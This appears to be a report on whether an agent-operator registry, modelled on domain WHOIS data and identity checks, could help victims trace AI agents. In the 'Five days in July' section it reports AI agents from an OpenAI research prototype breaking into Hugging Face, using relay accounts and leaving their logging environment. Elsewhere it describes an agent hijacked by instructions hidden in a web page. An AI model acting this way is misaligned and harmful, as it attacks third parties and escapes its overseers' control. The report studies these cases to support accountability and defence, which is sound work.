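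Another draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let the signer write and publish a description of itself, including its purpose and how many requests to expect. A signature doesn't prove that this description is accurate.

### Who answers for a booking?

Suppose a tour company uses Roomfinder's assistant. An employee asks it to hold some rooms for the summer, and it starts sub-agents that make 300 reservations at the small hotel. Roomfinder rents its model from an AI company and its servers from a cloud company. Several parties could help the hotel, but each has different information.

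| Party | What its records might show | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| The employee (user) | What the assistant was asked to do | This task |
| The tour company (operator) | Which employee gave the instruction | Its own use of the assistant |
| Roomfinder (software vendor) | Which customer's assistant made the reservations | The tour company's account |
| The AI company (model provider) | That Roomfinder's account was active, and perhaps the text sent to the model | Roomfinder's access, which would affect all its customers |
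| The cloud company (host) | That Roomfinder rented the address at that time | Roomfinder's servers |

Sub-agents lengthen the chain of responsibility, especially if another vendor runs them. DNSid, as Ihsanullah specifies it, deals with this by requiring every chain to end at a domain holder, never at another agent.

A domain can involve several parties too, but the registrant has a contract that makes it responsible for the name. The law is less settled for agents. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to do so. In one precedent from 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Whether a company should have to pay for its agent's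 actions even when the company took proper care is still an open question.

A registry entry for the tour company therefore wouldn't establish that it owes the hotel money. It would give the hotel someone to contact who can stop the bookings, which is probably more urgent.

### The model provider's customer records

Private customer records may identify the tour company better than any public list. Arbel and colleagues compare their credentials to payment cards. A shop checks that a card is valid, and the issuing bank knows whose it is. The bank discloses the owner's identity only when legally compelled to.

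A model provider could identify the customer behind an agent, much as a bank can identify an account holder. Customers normally need an account to pay for a hosted model, so a record exists without any new registration. In this respect, the account is the closest thing agents have to an address allocation. The need for a working payment method also makes a false name harder to keep up. If the provider keeps logs, it can also link an account to what an agent did at a particular time, which a public list of operators can't do.

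The hotel would first have to know which provider to ask, which is often the hardest part. If the tour company ran its own agent, the requests might come from a computer in its office while the model ran in a data centre elsewhere. The hotel's log would contain the office's address but nothing to identify the provider.

Even if the hotel finds the right provider, the provider's records may not identify who was using the agent. In the Roomfinder case, the AI company's customer is Roomfinder, and only Roomfinder knows about the tour company. If a thief uses somebody else's account, the records identify the account's owner instead of the thief. The provider may have deleted its logs by the time the hotel complains, or it may be in a country where a court order from the hotel's country has no force. If the agent runs on a downloaded open-weight model, there is no account to search.

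### Five days in July

The break-in at Hugging Face is a hard test for any of these records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had expelled the intruders, called in outside investigators and told the police.

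Hugging Face had plenty of evidence. Its own AI agents analysed a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours. Commercial AI services blocked this work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines. It still didn't know what model the intruders used, so it had no particular provider to ask. The intruders could have used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model with none.

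An address lookup would probably not have helped much either. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026), citing Reuters, says the agent launched the attack from space hosted by Modal, a cloud company. A lookup might have led to Modal, and Modal's records might then have led to a customer who was also a victim.

OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. The agents ran on several models, including an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI later added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, one of them as a relay.

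OpenAI spent those five days investigating, rather than hiding what it knew. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On 16 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems and began to revoke stolen credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face for help with the stolen credentials that belonged to that company. According to Willison, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruders had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

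#### What could a registry have added?

A public list of agents would have added almost nothing, because the agents had no reason to present an identifier. S. 5051 would not have covered them, and even a wider registry of commercial products would not have included an unreleased prototype.

A list of security contacts at AI companies might help more, since Hugging Face could have used one to send every company the times of the attack and ask whether the agents were theirs. But OpenAI was in touch on the day of the announcement, so the two companies could already reach each other, and still nobody had matched the evidence at one with the logs at the other.

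The most useful record would have been one kept inside OpenAI. If OpenAI had labelled each test run and kept the label with a log of everything the run sent out, it might have recognised its own agents on 16 July. A law could require such logs and a quick search of them after a serious attack. It would be more like the rule that aircraft carry flight recorders than like WHOIS. The logs might still miss what agents do after leaving the environment meant to record them, as these agents did.

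Identifying OpenAI led to a lawsuit. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. California knew whom to sue because of the two companies' investigations and OpenAI's own announcement. A criminal who had released the same agents would have had no reason to call Hugging Face, and finding them could have taken much longer than five days.

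### Four traces of a false booking

Back at the small hotel, the booking form has filled up again. How far the owner gets will depend on how the agent runs.

#### A signed commercial agent

The requests carry Roomfinder's signature. The hotel's server confirms that it is valid, so the owner sends Roomfinder a complaint with the times of the bookings and the signatures. Roomfinder searches its logs, finds the tour company's account and suspends it.

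The bookings may stop that afternoon. To recover its losses, the hotel also needs the tour company's name, and Roomfinder may refuse to disclose it without a court order. The signature has already led to Roomfinder, so an agent registry would add little unless it also listed the tour company. The trace fails if the hotel didn't save the signatures or Roomfinder didn't keep its logs.

#### An unsigned agent on a rented model

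This time the operator has written its own agent and put it on a rented server. The agent sends questions to a model provider and uses the answers to fill in the hotel's form. The hotel sees only the server's address.

An ordinary WHOIS lookup leads to the cloud company, which can find the customer who rented the server and shut it down. The police could then ask for the customer's name, and payments or files on the server might lead them to the model provider. The provider's account records would help them check the name, particularly if the operator had lied to the cloud company. The hotel would probably never learn which model the agent used, and wouldn't need to. If the operator paid for everything with stolen accounts, both companies would identify the wrong person.

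#### An agent on a home computer

The agent runs on an open-weight model on somebody's gaming PC, so no model provider or cloud company is involved. The lookup leads to a broadband company, which can usually match the IP address and time to a household but will normally require a legal order before giving the hotel a name.

The hotel would follow this same trace if a person had typed in the bookings by hand. In either case the trace may fail, because several people may share the connection or the traffic may have passed through a relay in another country. A registry would help only if the PC's owner had chosen to register the agent and have it identify itself, which somebody planning to flood a hotel with false bookings is unlikely to do.

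#### A hijacked registered agent

The bakery's purchasing agent has an accurate record in the identity registry. While looking for flour, it reads a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions, and it follows them and starts booking hotel rooms. It signs every request correctly. The hotel looks up the agent and finds the bakery's name and telephone number within seconds.

The bakery is innocent, but it can switch the agent off and revoke its identity. It is much like the owner of a legitimate website where someone has planted a phishing page. The registry has served its purpose well if the hotel's owner uses the entry to contact the bakery and doesn't treat it as proof of guilt.

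The registry can't help find the attacker. The bakery would have to check what its agent read before the agent's behaviour changed. If the agent's logs contain no hotel bookings, it may never have made them, and it's more likely that someone has copied its key.

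## How accurate was WHOIS data, and what improved it?

ICANN's *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Project Information* divides the accuracy of a WHOIS record into syntax, operability and identity. Syntax means that the record is well formed; for example, an email address contains an @ and a telephone number has the right number of digits. Operability means that the contact details work, so mail doesn't bounce and the telephone rings. Identity means that the person or company named is really the registrant.

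Suppose the owner of a fake online shop registers a domain as "Anna Berg, 12 Station Road", with a new free mailbox and a telephone number copied from a dentist's website. Software that tests only the format and the contact details would not detect the false identity, because every field is well formed, the mailbox works and the dentist's telephone rings. A bakery that moved last year has the opposite problem, because its name is genuine but letters go to its old address.

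### Looking for obvious fakes

For *Internet Management* (2005), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, looked for bad contact details in 300 randomly chosen domains from each of .com, .net and .org. GAO called data "patently false" if it looked obviously and intentionally false, without checking it against any other source.

They estimated that 2.31 million domains (5.14 percent) had patently false data in at least one required field and that 1.64 million (3.65 percent) had incomplete data. Because some had both problems, the total was 3.89 million (8.65 percent). This method would catch a telephone number consisting entirely of nines but miss a plausible false record such as Anna Berg's, so the true share of false records must have been higher.

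GAO then reported the 45 domains with patently false data to ICANN and checked them again after 30 days. Eleven holders had supplied new details that no longer looked false, though GAO didn't check whether those details were true. One domain, which was already due for deletion, was gone, and the other 33 records still had false data.

### One sample, three answers

ICANN hired NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, to find out how many plausible records were also correct. NORC's *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010) covers 1,419 domains from the five largest generic endings, with registrants in 16 countries. To count as accurate, a record had to pass three tests:

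1. The postal address could receive mail.
2. Some source other than WHOIS, such as a telephone directory, linked the registrant's name to that address.
3. The registrant confirmed by telephone that they held the domain and that all the details were right.

Only 23 percent of records passed all three.

NORC also tried a looser standard, accepting registrants the researchers had traced even if no directory linked the name to the address, and ignoring small mistakes. This doubled the share of accurate records to about 46 percent.

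In the same research, NORC treated 1,068 of the 1,419 records as belonging to ordinary people and organisations. It dealt separately with registrants that might be privacy or proxy services, which put their own details in the public record in place of the customer's. NORC found what it believed was a current telephone number for 797 of the 1,068 registrants, or 75 percent. Unlike the other two figures, this one isn't weighted to represent all domains.

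#### What the figures would mean for the hotel

Suppose a registry of agent operators had records of the same quality, and the owner of the small hotel used it to look up the operator of an agent that was flooding the hotel with false bookings.

If the record is among the 23 percent that are entirely accurate, the owner can write to the operator, and a lawyer can put the name and address on court papers.

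A record that passes only the looser test leads to the right operator after some investigation. NORC's interviewers searched directories and other sources for better telephone numbers than the ones in WHOIS, and for one individual in ten they had to try at least four numbers before they reached the person or gave up. They had from June to October 2009 to do this, while the hotel has one evening.

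At 75 percent, the owner would have a telephone number that probably belongs to the operator, but might reach only voicemail. NORC's interviewers looked for 1,068 registrants, located 797, and spoke to only 529, about half of those they looked for.

None of the figures measures how quickly a registrant would respond to an urgent complaint. People often ignore survey companies but might pay more attention to a hotel with 300 false bookings.

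#### Were the other records false?

The 77 percent figure includes many records that may have been completely accurate. In about a quarter of the sample, the address was deliverable and NORC had either linked the registrant to it or found a telephone number, but nobody gave an interview.

Eight percent of records failed every test, but not all of these were deliberate fakes. NORC judged only 0.6 percent of names to be patently false. One registrant whose domain name contained their full name had typed "self" in the name field. The researchers searched for the full name, found a telephone number and got confirmation.

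The most accurate records belonged to privacy and proxy services. A service has no reason to hide its own name and address, and under ICANN's definition it counts as the registrant. Such a record can pass every test without showing who uses the domain. A registry that lists only model providers or software vendors could be close to 100 percent accurate in the same sense, but the hotel still wouldn't learn which tour company made the bookings.

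### Why people gave wrong details

NORC attributed most errors to privacy concerns and carelessness. WHOIS had no equivalent of an unlisted phone number, so some people gave a partial name or a post office box. Many of them were still willing to talk when an interviewer found them.

Others saw no harm in a wrong record. The most common mistake was an address the registrant hadn't updated after moving. One woman had given the address of the person whose computer she had used. Some registrants held so many domains that they weren't sure whether a particular one was theirs. More than 20 percent of those interviewed had never heard of WHOIS.

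The registration forms also made the data less accurate, because they could have separate name and address fields for the registrant and the administrative, technical and billing contacts. Some people filled in one contact properly and left the registrant field blank. People in China had to convert their details into Latin letters, and NORC then had to convert them back to check them, which introduced new errors.

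Nobody asked registrants to prove their names and addresses. NORC suggested that registrars could require these to match the details on the credit card, but noted that a thief could use a stolen card. It also expected greater accuracy to cost more, and registrants to pay for it through higher fees. Registrars would have to act together, or those that checked would lose customers to the rest.

### ICANN's own tests

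ICANN regularly tested WHOIS records from 2015 to 2018 through its Accuracy Reporting System. The final results, in the *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Phase 2 Cycle 6 Report* (2018), come from a sample of 12,000 domains taken that January. Some records became corrupted during processing, so the telephone and postal tests covered 11,162 domains.

In 98 percent of records, at least one email address or telephone number worked. But in only 55.5 percent did every email address, telephone number and postal address work for all three listed contacts. Telephone numbers were the least reliable. They all connected in 81 percent of North American records but in only 35 percent of those from Asia and the Pacific. 82.2 percent of records passed every format check.

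The 98 percent figure is high partly because the tests were easy to pass and didn't require anyone to reply. An email address passed if its server accepted a connection and the message didn't bounce within a day. A telephone number passed if it produced a ringtone or a busy signal. ICANN's contractor mailed no letters and mostly relied on software to judge whether a postal address was deliverable. The fake shop's mailbox and the dentist's telephone number would both pass.

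#### Neater records, fewer working telephones

Over the six rounds that tested whether contact details worked, the share of records with all details well-formed rose from 73 to 82 percent. The share with all details working started at 65 percent, peaked at 70, and then fell to 55.5.

Most of the fall in accuracy came from telephone numbers. ICANN thought that some registrants or registrars might have altered or removed numbers before a new European privacy law took effect. Removal can't explain much of the fall, since missing numbers made up less than 1 percent of telephone errors in the last round. But the number of disconnected lines had quadrupled in six months. ICANN rechecked its testing process but did not settle on a cause.

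#### Why nobody tested identity

ICANN planned a third phase that would check identity, but it never decided whether or how to do so, and the project's description still lists that phase as "TBD". NORC's study gives an idea of the work involved. To complete 529 interviews, NORC needed speakers of several languages and spent months searching for telephone numbers.

ICANN paused the programme in 2018, when registrars stopped publishing most contact details. It later considered asking registrars for the hidden records. According to GAC's *Registration Data Issues*, a briefing for the committee of governments that advises ICANN, ICANN concluded in October 2023 that its wish to measure accuracy did not outweigh registrants' privacy rights. It has therefore published no comparable results for more than eight years.

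### What improved the data?

Since 2003, ICANN has required registrars to show customers their registration data once a year and ask them to correct it. The reminders seem to have had little effect by 2009, when NORC interviewed registrants. Old addresses were still the most common error they reported, and a fifth of them didn't know what WHOIS was. There was no comparison group, so it's impossible to know how much worse the data would have been without reminders.

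ICANN's 2013 contract for registrars went further. Within 15 days of a registration, the registrar must check the format of the details and get the registrant to confirm either an email address or a telephone number, usually by clicking a link. If the registrant doesn't respond, the registrar must suspend the domain or verify the details by hand. The domain can be in use during those 15 days.

ICANN's last round of tests allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because domains registered before their registrar's new contract had to meet only the 2009 rules.

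| Share of domains where, for all contacts | Older domains, 2009 rules | Newer domains, 2013 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone numbers are well formed | 87.8% | 94.5% |
| Telephone numbers connect | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| Email addresses work | 89.5% | 93.9% |
| Postal addresses are deliverable | 98.8% | 98.9% |

The newer domains had better formatted telephone numbers, but these were no more likely to connect. Email addresses were about four percentage points better. We would expect this if registrars nearly always choose to confirm the email address, which costs them almost nothing. But the domains' age could also explain the difference, because people abandon mailboxes over time.

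#### Chasing individual errors

ICANN also passed the errors it found to its compliance staff to follow up with registrars. It opened 19,625 cases from the first five rounds of tests and closed 11,445 of them, or 58 percent, before sending the registrar a first notice.

One reason was that the test results took four to five months to reach the compliance staff. In the fifth round, half of the cases that were closed early involved records that had changed since the test, and another 18 percent involved domains that no longer existed.

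When ICANN sent a notice, the domain usually went offline. It was suspended in 59 to 70 percent of these cases, depending on the round, and its data was changed or updated in 16 to 28 percent. Suspension may be a good outcome if the registrant is a scammer, but an honest business that missed an email would lose its website until it responded.

#### European rules

Article 28 of the European Union's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate registration data and publish their procedures for verifying it. According to the directive's preamble, they should verify at least one way of contacting the registrant, either before or after registration. This minimum is close to what ICANN's contract already required.

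CENTR, the association of European country registries, reports in *ICANN84 highlights from the discussions on DNS abuse* that European Commission representatives pressed for identity checks on companies and other legal entities. Legal entities are easier to check than private individuals, at least where a business register is open to searches.

Practice still varies widely among country registries. Smaller ones lack automated tools and access to official registers, according to *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber*, a report in the German trade newsletter Domain Brief.

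### Should the check come first?

In draft wording from March, GAC (2026) noted that many malicious domains operate for only a few hours or days. A phishing site can therefore collect passwords and disappear before the registrar's fifteen-day deadline for confirming the registrant's details.

The governments on the committee therefore recommended in November 2025, and again in March 2026, that registrars verify contact details *before* a new domain starts to work. Their main evidence is INFERMAL, a 2024 study of malicious domains, which found that checks at account creation or before purchase were associated with 70 percent fewer malicious registrations.

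Registrars doubt that the change would achieve as much as that figure suggests. They want more evidence from country domains, where some registries already check early. They have also asked for as much flexibility as possible, because their businesses differ and many already have their own measures against abuse. INFERMAL itself warned against basing rules on the 70 percent figure alone, without considering the effect on legitimate users. A registrar that checks early may also charge more or sell fewer domains in bulk, and either could deter criminals.

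The cost would depend heavily on which check the rule required. Confirming an email address before activation would mostly change the order of steps that registrars already take. A customer who clicked the link at once would hardly notice, but one who mistyped the address would have a website that didn't work. Anna Berg's new mailbox would pass this check as easily on day 1 as on day 15. Checking her identity would require a document or an official register, and NORC's warning about rising fees applies to that kind of check.

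CENTR would prefer registrars to adjust the check to the risk, give registrants reasonable time to answer, and not treat every customer as a possible criminal.

The governments repeated their request after ICANN's meeting in Bali in October 2026. Registrars are willing to keep talking, and the governments want the talks to continue until the next meeting in March, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*. The request was not formal advice to ICANN's board, so the 15-day rule stands for now.

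### How accurate would an agent registry be?

Domain registrants have always filled in their own records. An agent registry would start the same way if it relied on self-attestation, as S. 5051 would allow for up to 180 days. Its accuracy would depend on who had to register.

If only the companies that supply agents register, the list will be fairly short. Most of these companies will be real businesses that want access to large platforms and have staff to handle the paperwork, so their entries should be much more accurate than the average WHOIS record.

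If every operator registers, NORC's figures are a better guide. The bakery's manager might enter the name of the contractor who set up the purchasing agent, or type "self". A registry that only asked for details would probably get fully correct entries from a minority of operators and a usable contact for most. But the bakery would have a motive to fix errors that many domain holders lacked. Many domains sit unused, so their owners don't care if a registrar suspends them. If a bad entry stopped the agent from ordering flour, the bakery would correct it that week.

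#### Entries that are out of date

ICANN's compliance staff often found that a domain's record had changed, or the domain no longer existed, within five months. Entries for individual short-lived agents would go out of date much faster.

An entry that stays in the registry after its agent is shut down does little harm as long as it names the right operator. It could help the hotel trace last month's bookings. An entry that isn't updated when the operator changes is worse. Suppose the bakery's owner sells the business in March, including the purchasing agent, and nobody updates the registry. In June an attacker hijacks the agent, and it starts booking hotel rooms. The hotel calls the former owner, who can no longer switch it off.

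An annual reminder would come too late to prevent this. A registry could instead make the operator's entry expire unless someone confirms it about once a month, and it could keep dated copies of old entries. Operators might find monthly emails annoying, but their software could send the reminder to whoever is currently paying for the agent.

#### When to verify

A 15-day verification window would be too long for an agent that finishes its work in an afternoon, and verifying every sub-agent before it starts would be just as impractical.

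The solution is to verify each operator once, before any of its agents can use an identifier. The total cost of proper identity checks would then depend on the number of operators, not the number of agents. For a company, the check could use a business register, as GLEIF's does. Private individuals would need something like Estonia's digital identity, which most countries don't have.

#### Signatures and names

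Under the three meanings of accuracy, a valid signature is closer to a working email address than to a verified name. It is a better test than ICANN's because the hotel can repeat it with every request and recognise the same key later. But an agent registered to Anna Berg would pass every time, because the test doesn't verify the name.

A signature is evidence of the signer's name only if somebody checked the name on file before accepting the key, and the hotel still has to trust whoever checked it. A useful entry would therefore show what the registry verified, how and when. The hotel should draw quite different conclusions from "Email address confirmed, 3 March" and "company number checked against the national register, 3 March".

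Stricter checks could also change how people cheat. NORC found no stolen identities among the 529 registrants it interviewed, since none of them denied having registered the domain. It suggested that theft may have been unnecessary because anyone could enter a false name or none at all. Once an agent registry rejects invented names, cheats have a reason to steal a real person's documents, and the hotel's complaint may go to a victim who has never used an AI agent.

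#### Measuring accuracy

ICANN could no longer measure accuracy once the records were hidden from the public, because it had no agreed right to see them. A new registry could avoid this by writing regular audits into its terms from the start. Each audit would check a small random sample, with strict limits on who sees the data.

The audit could also test how quickly operators respond to complaints, which ICANN's tests did not. An auditor could send a sample of operators a harmless test complaint about one of their agents and record how long they take to identify and pause the agent.

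## Did identifying registrants reduce abuse?

Registration data can reduce abuse by deterring people who fear being traced or by helping others stop abusers. There is little evidence that WHOIS deterred anyone, but it did help investigators, sometimes even when the registration details were false.

### What criminals put in the record

In *A Study of Whois Privacy and Proxy Service Abuse*, Clayton and Mansfield examined more than 70,000 domains for ICANN in 2012 and 2013. They wanted to know whether criminals used privacy and proxy services more than other people did, and whether the criminals who didn't use them could be reached by phone.

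Clayton and Mansfield built a separate sample for each type of crime. Phishing domains came from five lists of fake login pages reported in one week of April 2012. Fake banks and law firms came from a website that collects reports of advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay to release money that doesn't exist. To find unlicensed pharmacies, two researchers entered drug names into a search engine every day for a year. Clayton and Mansfield then chose lawful counterparts, such as real banks, law firms and licensed pharmacies. They also separated the domains that phishers had registered from legitimate sites that phishers had broken into.

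Callers phoned a sample of the plausible telephone numbers in the records and asked, in the registrant's own language, whether the person who answered had registered the domain. Clayton and Mansfield counted a registrant as impossible to reach if a privacy or proxy service hid the details, if the number was missing or dead, or if the person who answered denied registering the domain. An unanswered call was not enough, because the registrant might have been out.

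| Group of domains | Used a privacy or proxy service | Impossible to reach by telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Registered for phishing | 31.2% | 92.5% |
| Unlicensed pharmacies | 54.8% | 91.8% |
| Advance-fee fraud | 46.5% | 88.9% |
| Honest sites that phishers broke into | 24.7% | 61.7% |
| Adult websites | 44.2% | 55.1% |
| Banks | 28.2% | 44.6% |
| Law firms | 13.4% | 33.6% |
| Legal pharmacies | 8.8% | 24.2% |

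About nine in ten registrants in the three criminal groups were impossible to reach, but they hid in different ways. More than half of the unlicensed pharmacies used a privacy or proxy service, while most phishers gave a useless telephone number or none. If ICANN had banned privacy services, the pharmacies could have given useless numbers or none, as most phishers did.

A ban would also have affected many honest users. Banks hid their details almost as often as phishers did, so a hidden record is poor evidence of bad intent. Clayton and Mansfield suspect this was because the employees who set up the banks' domains didn't want to be called at night whenever online banking failed.

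These figures can't measure how many would-be criminals the registration form deterred, because those people registered no domains to sample. Better evidence comes from registries that changed their rules.

### China's paper forms

In 2007 and 2008, a .cn domain cost as little as one yuan (10 to 15 US cents) and required little paperwork. Spammers bought large numbers of them and discarded each one when email filters started to block it. On 14 December 2009, the Chinese registry began requiring paper applications. Applicants had to submit a business licence and an identity card, and private individuals could no longer register, according to KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site.

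*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) tracked the domains advertised in spam from November 2009 to March 2010. Spammers almost stopped registering .cn names within days of the change. They kept sending spam with .cn links for about six weeks, apparently because they had a stockpile of names. In late January, they switched to Russian .ru names within a week. They were soon registering these as fast as they had once registered .cn names, and the total volume of spam didn't change.

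KrebsOnSecurity reported that Russia planned to introduce a similar identity rule on 1 April. If the rule took effect on time, it hadn't driven the spammers out by August. eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reported that .ru names made up a third of the different domains the security company M86 saw in spam that month.

It is unclear whether the identity rule drove spammers out of .cn, because the lowest price rose to 69 yuan, or about $10, at around the same time. A spammer would have paid about $10,000 for 1,000 domains, instead of at most $150. China still checks identities, but ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) lists .cn among the most abused domain endings.

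### Denmark's scam shops

The Danish registry introduced identity checks in November 2017. Danes must log in with a state-issued digital identity, which the registry uses to look them up in the national register of people or companies. The registry assesses each foreign customer's risk and asks the riskier ones for documents, according to Punktum dk's *We work for safety on the internet*.

That month, 3,075 active web shops under .dk were probably scams, or 6.73 percent of all .dk shops, according to *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* by DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk. By the end of March 2018, the number had fallen to 475, or 1.03 percent. DIFO then tightened the checks on foreigners, and about 50 remained, according to its *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

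This is the best evidence that identity checks can clear scams out of one part of the internet. The checks worked because DIFO closed the domains of people who couldn't or wouldn't prove who they were, which it could do without finding out their identities.

DIFO's figures don't show whether the scammers opened new shops under .com. Some probably did, but moving may have hurt them more than it hurt the spammers who left .cn. Few people care which country's domain appears in a spam link, but a Danish shopper may trust a .dk shop more than a foreign one. Since June 2026, a .dk lookup has also shown whether the registrant has passed an identity check, according to Punktum dk's *We are now displaying the registrant's ID status* (2026).

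Punktum dk, as the registry is now called, still reports little abuse. Danish telecoms companies block 3,578 domains under court orders, of which only 7 are .dk names and 1,009 are .com names (full breakdown in Punktum dk's *dk a secure domain*). But .com has more than 100 times as many names as .dk, so these counts overstate the difference in abuse.

#### A rule that nobody checked

The United States has a similar rule for .us, which is open only to people and organisations with a link to the country. Registrants' details must also be public. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that the consulting firm Interisle still found 30,000 .us phishing domains in the year to April 2023. Criminals used at least 109 of them against the US Postal Service and its customers.

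GoDaddy, which runs the .us registry, said that all registrants must certify their link to the United States. On its own sales page, the answer "I am a citizen of the US" was already selected, so a phisher in any country could pass the certification without changing the form. GoDaddy said it also made spot checks.

### What phishers look for

The 70 percent figure that governments cite in favour of early checks comes from *INFERMAL*, an ICANN-funded study by Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025). They collected 14,474 domains that criminals had registered for phishing and recorded each registrar's prices, payment methods, customer checks and other features for each domain ending. They then estimated how each feature related to the number of phishing domains.

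Low prices and automation attracted phishers. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49 percent more malicious domains, and free web hosting with 88 percent more. Letting software register domains or open accounts through an API was associated with 401 percent more.

Restrictions on who could register a domain were associated with 63 percent fewer malicious domains. ICANN's clarifications attribute this figure to identity verification and similar measures, but Nosyk and colleagues calculated it for 14 kinds of restriction combined. Only one of these required registrants to show identification, while others required a local address or membership of a profession.

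The 70 percent figure, for early checks of email addresses and telephone numbers, comes from a model that predicts the number of malicious domains without adjusting for how many domains a registrar sells. A registrar with few customers will therefore tend to look safe. The model also links free security certificates with 81 percent fewer malicious domains, although phishers have good reason to want such certificates.

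Nosyk and colleagues also compared the malicious domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones. Restrictions still reduced a domain's odds of being malicious by about 19 percent. Early checks of contact details made no clear difference. They may be worthwhile anyway, but the 70 percent figure is weak evidence for them.

None of these comparisons shows what would happen if every registrar adopted the same rules. Nosyk and colleagues expect that some criminals would steal identities or break into legitimate websites instead.

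### How false details helped investigators

People who invent details tend to reuse them. Suppose that a shopper reports cheap-trainers.example, the fake shop registered to "Anna Berg". An investigator searches for other domains with the same details and finds these records:

| Domain | Name | Email | Telephone | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap-trainers.example | Anna Berg | shop4471@mail.example | 555 0101 | 2 March 2016 |
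| parcel-fee.example | Carl Holm | shop4471@mail.example | 555 0188 | 2 March 2016 |
| tax-refund.example | Eva Lund | lund92@mail.example | 555 0188 | 9 March 2016 |
| berg-pottery.example | Anna Berg | anna@berg-pottery.example | 555 0123 | 14 May 2009 |

The fake shop shares a mailbox with parcel-fee.example, which shares a telephone number with tax-refund.example. The same person probably registered all three, so email providers can block the tax site before it sends any messages. Nobody has learned the person's name, and all the names in the first three rows may be false.

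The fourth record shares only a name with the fake shop, and its owner is probably a potter who is also called Anna Berg. A shared name is weaker evidence of a link than a shared mailbox, which normally belongs to one person or business.

This method worked on a large scale in Europe. Over 14 months in 2015 and 2016, customers registered 824,121 new .eu domains, of which 20,870 ended up on lists of malicious domains, according to Desmet's *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in the EU TLD*. *Exploring the Ecosystem of Malicious Domain Registrations in the .eu TLD* (2017) used registrants' details to help trace at least 80 percent of the malicious domains to 20 campaigns.

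Clayton and Mansfield explain that it's hard to invent many sets of registration details without leaving a pattern. They add that some criminals used their real names early in their careers, so linking false records could occasionally lead to a true one. They also suggest that people who register misspellings of famous domains hide their details mainly to keep their registrations from being linked. A company that sees one owner behind 500 misspelled names can deal with them all in one legal action.

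Some abusive registrants still reveal themselves by reusing a name. Deacon, in *Privacy/Proxy Services*, looked at abusive domains from spring 2024 and found odd registrant names, such as "sili sili", on many registrations. But only 12 percent of the domains he studied showed a registrant.

Investigators can also link domains without registrants' details. Infoblox's *Prolific Puma* describes how the security company discovered a large link-shortening service for criminals by analysing domain name system data.

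### Suspending the domain

A registrar or registry can put a domain on hold, which removes it from the domain name system. A phishing page may still be on its server, but the link in the victim's email no longer leads there. The registrar needs evidence of phishing to do this, but it doesn't need to know who the phisher is.

Complainants often go to the hosting company first, because it can remove the page. Clayton and Mansfield note that complainants usually find the host by looking up the site's IP address. The domain's registration data was therefore only occasionally important for getting a site taken down, though a plainly false record could help persuade a registrar to act.

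Denmark's experience is a rough test of suspension without identity checks. In 2010, seven years before those checks began, its registry adopted a rule that let it quickly suspend misspelled versions of other people's domains. Cases fell from around 900 in 2009 to about 200 in 2011, according to Truelsen, the registry's chief executive.

Suspension is less effective if criminals can easily go elsewhere. In September 2010 eNom, a large registrar, agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues identified 1,223 eNom domains that led to pharmacies advertised in spam that autumn. By late January, eNom had put 825 of them on hold, although it isn't certain how many of these suspensions resulted from the agreement. The owners moved another 151 to other registrars, 100 of them to a single registrar within three days. eNom had only 9 percent of the pharmacy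 domains in the spam to begin with.

Most of those suspensions came on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the last spam in the sample. Earlier research had found that domains in one large spam operation lasted less than six days on average, so many of the suspended domains had probably already served their purpose.

Registrars can now act much faster. In Nosyk and colleagues' phishing sample, domains that the researchers hadn't reported went offline on average 61 minutes after they appeared on a public list of phishing sites. This average excludes domains that stayed up for more than a month. Quick suspension limits the damage from each site, but registrars that acted faster didn't attract noticeably fewer phishers, perhaps because an hour is long enough to steal some passwords.

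Abuse remains common. By June 2026, security companies had blocklisted 10 percent of all generic domains registered in 2025 (Rose and Aaron, 2026, *Submission of Interisle research report*). Five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted domains, and at one registrar nearly 88 percent of new domains were blocklisted (CircleID, *Cybercriminals are driving significant domain name market demand*). ICANN requires all registrars of generic domains to collect registrants' details, so this requirement can't explain why a few have so much more abuse than the rest.

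### Agents with honest operators

A registry of AI agents would mostly list operators who are willing to be found. It could still help with accidents.

Suppose the bakery's purchasing agent gets an error message from a small mill's website and submits the same order 600 times. If the agent carries an identifier, the mill can look up the bakery and call. The bakery will want to fix the fault at once, because it wants only one delivery.

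Denmark's experience suggests that contacting people can be enough to stop abuse. In 2025, Punktum dk contacted 953 registrants about suspected abuse of their domains but suspended only 12 domains after complaints. It reports that after it contacts the registrant and the hosting company, the abuse stops or the site soon closes. Some of the registrants may have been criminals, and in some cases the hosting company may have stopped the abuse.

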